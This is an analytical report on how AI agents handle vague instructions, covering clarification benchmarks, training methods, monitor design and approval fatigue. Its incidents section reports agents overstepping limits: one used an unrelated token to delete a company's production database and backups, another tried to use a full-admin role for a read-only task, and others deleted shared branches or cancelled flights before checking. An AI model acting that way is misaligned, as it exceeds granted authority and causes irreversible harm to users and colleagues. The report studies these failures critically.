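Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague phrase can do more harm than omitting the detail. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick one, whereas an agent whose instructions don't mention a file may realize it needs to ask. In Huang and colleagues' test, however, success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, possibly because nobody answered questions, so realizing that something was missing didn't help.

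The agents often asked poor questions. Their most common fault was combining several questions into one. A model that reviewed the transcripts also judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the runs in which it asked any. The simulated user was also easier to deal with than most people, because it answered immediately and knew exactly what was missing.

To find out whether agents consider the user's time, Pu and colleagues changed what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told the user was a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 percentage points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.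 Whether those 80 were worth asking depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues did not try to measure.

All of the models in this study have since been replaced by their makers' newer ones, which may ask more or less often.

### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job," meaning a long computation on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

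Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that it has the right job. Deleting the wrong one would destroy six hours of a colleague's work, and asking would take three minutes of the user's time. The expected loss from guessing is 18 minutes (5 percent of 360), so the agent should ask. It would have to be more than 99.2 percent sure (1 − 3/360) before guessing lost less time than asking.

If the job saves its progress and a wrong guess would lose the colleague only ten minutes, guessing loses half a minute on average and the question isn't worth asking. An agent can sometimes create this situation by pausing a job instead of deleting it, which is also the best choice if the user is away.

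The calculation assumes that the user can answer. If the support assistant asked a customer what the operator meant by "account access," the question would take three minutes and would not reduce the risk of a wrong guess.

It also assumes that the agent's 95 percent estimate is accurate. Agents that acted on the vaguest targets in UnderSpecBench were wrong about three times in four. An agent that is wrong that often but nearly certain it is right will skip most of the questions it should ask. Asking takes three minutes of the user's time, while a wrong guess takes six hours of a colleague's, so an agent that counts only its own user's time will guess too often.

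### Knowing when to hold back

An evaluation that counts only wrong guesses would reward an agent for asking about everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and right to refuse or ask in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acted or always asked would score zero, and one that chose at random would score at most 25 percent.

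The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 percent. These were leading models in the first half of 2026. On average, the 17 models correctly acted in 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and correctly held back in 59.1 percent of the others.

Gemini and Opus reached almost the same score in different ways. Gemini was right more often when it should have acted (90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for Opus), and Opus was right more often when it should have held back (79.0 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for Gemini). Gemini might therefore be preferable for work that is easy to undo, and Opus for controlling bank transfers.

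As in UnderSpecBench, the potential consequences of acting made little difference to how often the models held back. Half of the tasks involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and half were only requests for information. In the versions where the agent should have held back, the models refused or asked a question in 63.0 percent of the tasks involving changes and 62.0 percent of the requests for information.

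In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An agent should check that it can carry out the whole instruction before taking an irreversible step.

More context would not have prevented many of these failures. In the tasks where the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work, 74 percent of the failures involved an agent that went ahead after a tool had already shown it the sign.

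### Teaching a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained small models to decide when to ask for clarification and what to ask. In one of their examples, a user asks for an amount from a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019 but doesn't give the year. Prompting alone didn't work for these models. One prompt made the model ask for clarification on every question, clear or not. Another let the model choose, and it asked for clarification on 41.0 percent of the clear questions but only 32.9 percent of the ambiguous ones.

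The CIGAsk training method gives the model two extra rewards. One measures whether the user's reply was informative. A separate, fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises the probability from 20 to 80 percent, the gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The model earns little for asking "Could you provide more context?" if the user only repeats the question, but much more for asking "Which period are you asking about?" because the reply supplies the missing detail.

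The other reward is for timing. The model gains 0.3 points for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. When a question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking for clarification and gets nothing for answering directly.

After training, the larger model asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 percent of the clear ones. When trained without the timing reward, it asked about only 17.1 percent of the ambiguous ones, so rewarding correct answers and informative replies wasn't enough to make it ask about most of them.

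Even after training, three in five of the model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. About 16 percent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Unnecessary requests may be fine in a chat, where an answer takes seconds, but they are a bigger problem for an agent that has to wait for someone to return.

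The timing reward also requires somebody to label each question as clear or ambiguous. This is easy when a year is missing, but people would disagree about whether "account access" is ambiguous. The model would learn to ask whenever the labeler would have been in doubt.

The method can also help agents that use tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a very small model to watch an agent at work and ask a simulated user questions. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent succeeded slightly less often than with no questions (14.9 percent against 15.4). Training the model to score well with a judge of question quality lowered success further, to 13.2 percent; a question can be polite, clear and relevant without getting the agent any information it needs. Training it on how much the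 replies revealed raised success to 17.8 percent, with only 1.3 questions per task.

Larger models may need less training. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, used only a prompt, which told the model to report its confidence in its next action separately from its doubt about the request. A shopping agent may be unsure because forty shirts match the description, or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev's agent asked a question whenever its doubt about the request passed a fixed threshold. In a test based on household tasks, this improved a combined measure of missed and unnecessary questions by an average of 73 percent over a prompt for a single confidence score, across five models including GPT-5.1.

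However, a fixed threshold does not account for the stakes. In the cancelled-job example, a 5 percent doubt justified a question when six hours of work were at risk, but not when only ten minutes were. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to consider how much loss or damage an action would cause before deciding whether to ask, but none of these training methods teaches that directly.

### Earlier instructions and approvals

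Arbitrators would want to know whether agents use past dealings to resolve an ambiguity, and whether they read too much into those dealings. There is little evidence on either question, because the main tests of incomplete instructions give an agent a single task with no earlier conversation to learn from.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's work on the second model that checks Claude Code's actions in automatic mode. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to take a risky action beyond what the user had authorized. The checking model let through 17 percent of them, or about nine.

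In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one kind of miss, the user had said "Clean up the PR," referring to a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In another, the model relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern," and Mittenthal's test of repetition would imply the same. The nine misses show that a model can read too much into an old approval, but they don't show how often agents do it.

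Anthropic also hides the agent's own comments from the checking model. Otherwise, an agent's claim that the user had "implicitly approved" an action might mislead the checking model. The checking model performed worse when Anthropic included the agent's comments and tool results.

A direct test would give agents the same unclear instruction after different histories. In some runs the user would have approved a similar action once, in others ten times, and in others ten times under different conditions. A good agent would rely more on ten approvals than on one and notice when the conditions had changed. The test would also need runs in which the user had seen the earlier actions without commenting, because arbitrators have had the most trouble interpreting silence.

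### Incidents

Case reports can show how these failures happen outside tests. In April 2026, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* described an incident the day before at PocketOS, the car rental software company he founded. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single command to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

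The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also worked for deleting live data, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that Crane and Railway both said the company had its data back.

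Ji and colleagues treat this as a case of a missing limit, because the user meant the agent to work only in staging and nothing in the instruction enforced that. This explanation is incomplete. Crane also reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had violated. If the agent had those rules when it acted, it disregarded at least some limits that were already in place.

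The agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, though, because the agent wrote it afterward, in answer to a question that assumed the agent was at fault. Arbitrators prefer notes made at the time to later testimony for similar reasons. A log of what the agent had read before the deletion would be better evidence.

Even without a written rule, the agent's reading was hard to defend, because nothing the company had said or done suggested that it wanted the agent to use a token meant for something else. An employee who found the token would know that being able to use it didn't mean they had permission to.

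Anthropic describes smaller cases adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The instruction did not say whether the user meant those branches or only the copies on their own computer. As with the cancelled job, one short question would have resolved the ambiguity.

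An AI agent can overstep even when its instructions are clear. In August 2026, Anthropic described an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control. A model that checked the agent's actions blocked this one because the role didn't match the task. Better rules of interpretation would not have prevented the attempt, because "read-only" was already clear.

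These reports have the same weakness as published awards, because somebody chose to publish them for a reason. Crane was arguing that two companies sold unsafe products, and Anthropic was explaining what its new safeguard could stop. Nobody publishes a report when an agent reads "clean up old branches" correctly, so the incidents can't show how common such mistakes are.

### What an approval shows

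The usual safeguard against an agent misreading its instructions is to make it ask permission before each risky step. In its account of automatic mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it later reported 97 percent. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users aren't paying attention. If 93 percent of the actions were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93 percent of them. To find out, researchers have to see how users respond to a prompt they should reject.

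Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The checking model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not risking their own code, so users who are might reject more of the commands.

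If the testers are typical, an approval is almost no evidence that an action was acceptable. They approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. If people approve, say, 97 percent of harmless ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command was harmless by only about 1.12 (0.97/0.864). Acceptance under Mittenthal's tests requires knowledge, and someone who clicks "approve" without reading doesn't know what they are accepting. An agent therefore has little evidence of a settled practice even after a hundred such clicks.

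People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some may have changed their minds, but users who reject that many plans are evidently reading at least some of them. An approved plan to "delete these four branches from the shared server" is therefore much better evidence of what the user wants than four separate approvals given in the middle of other work.
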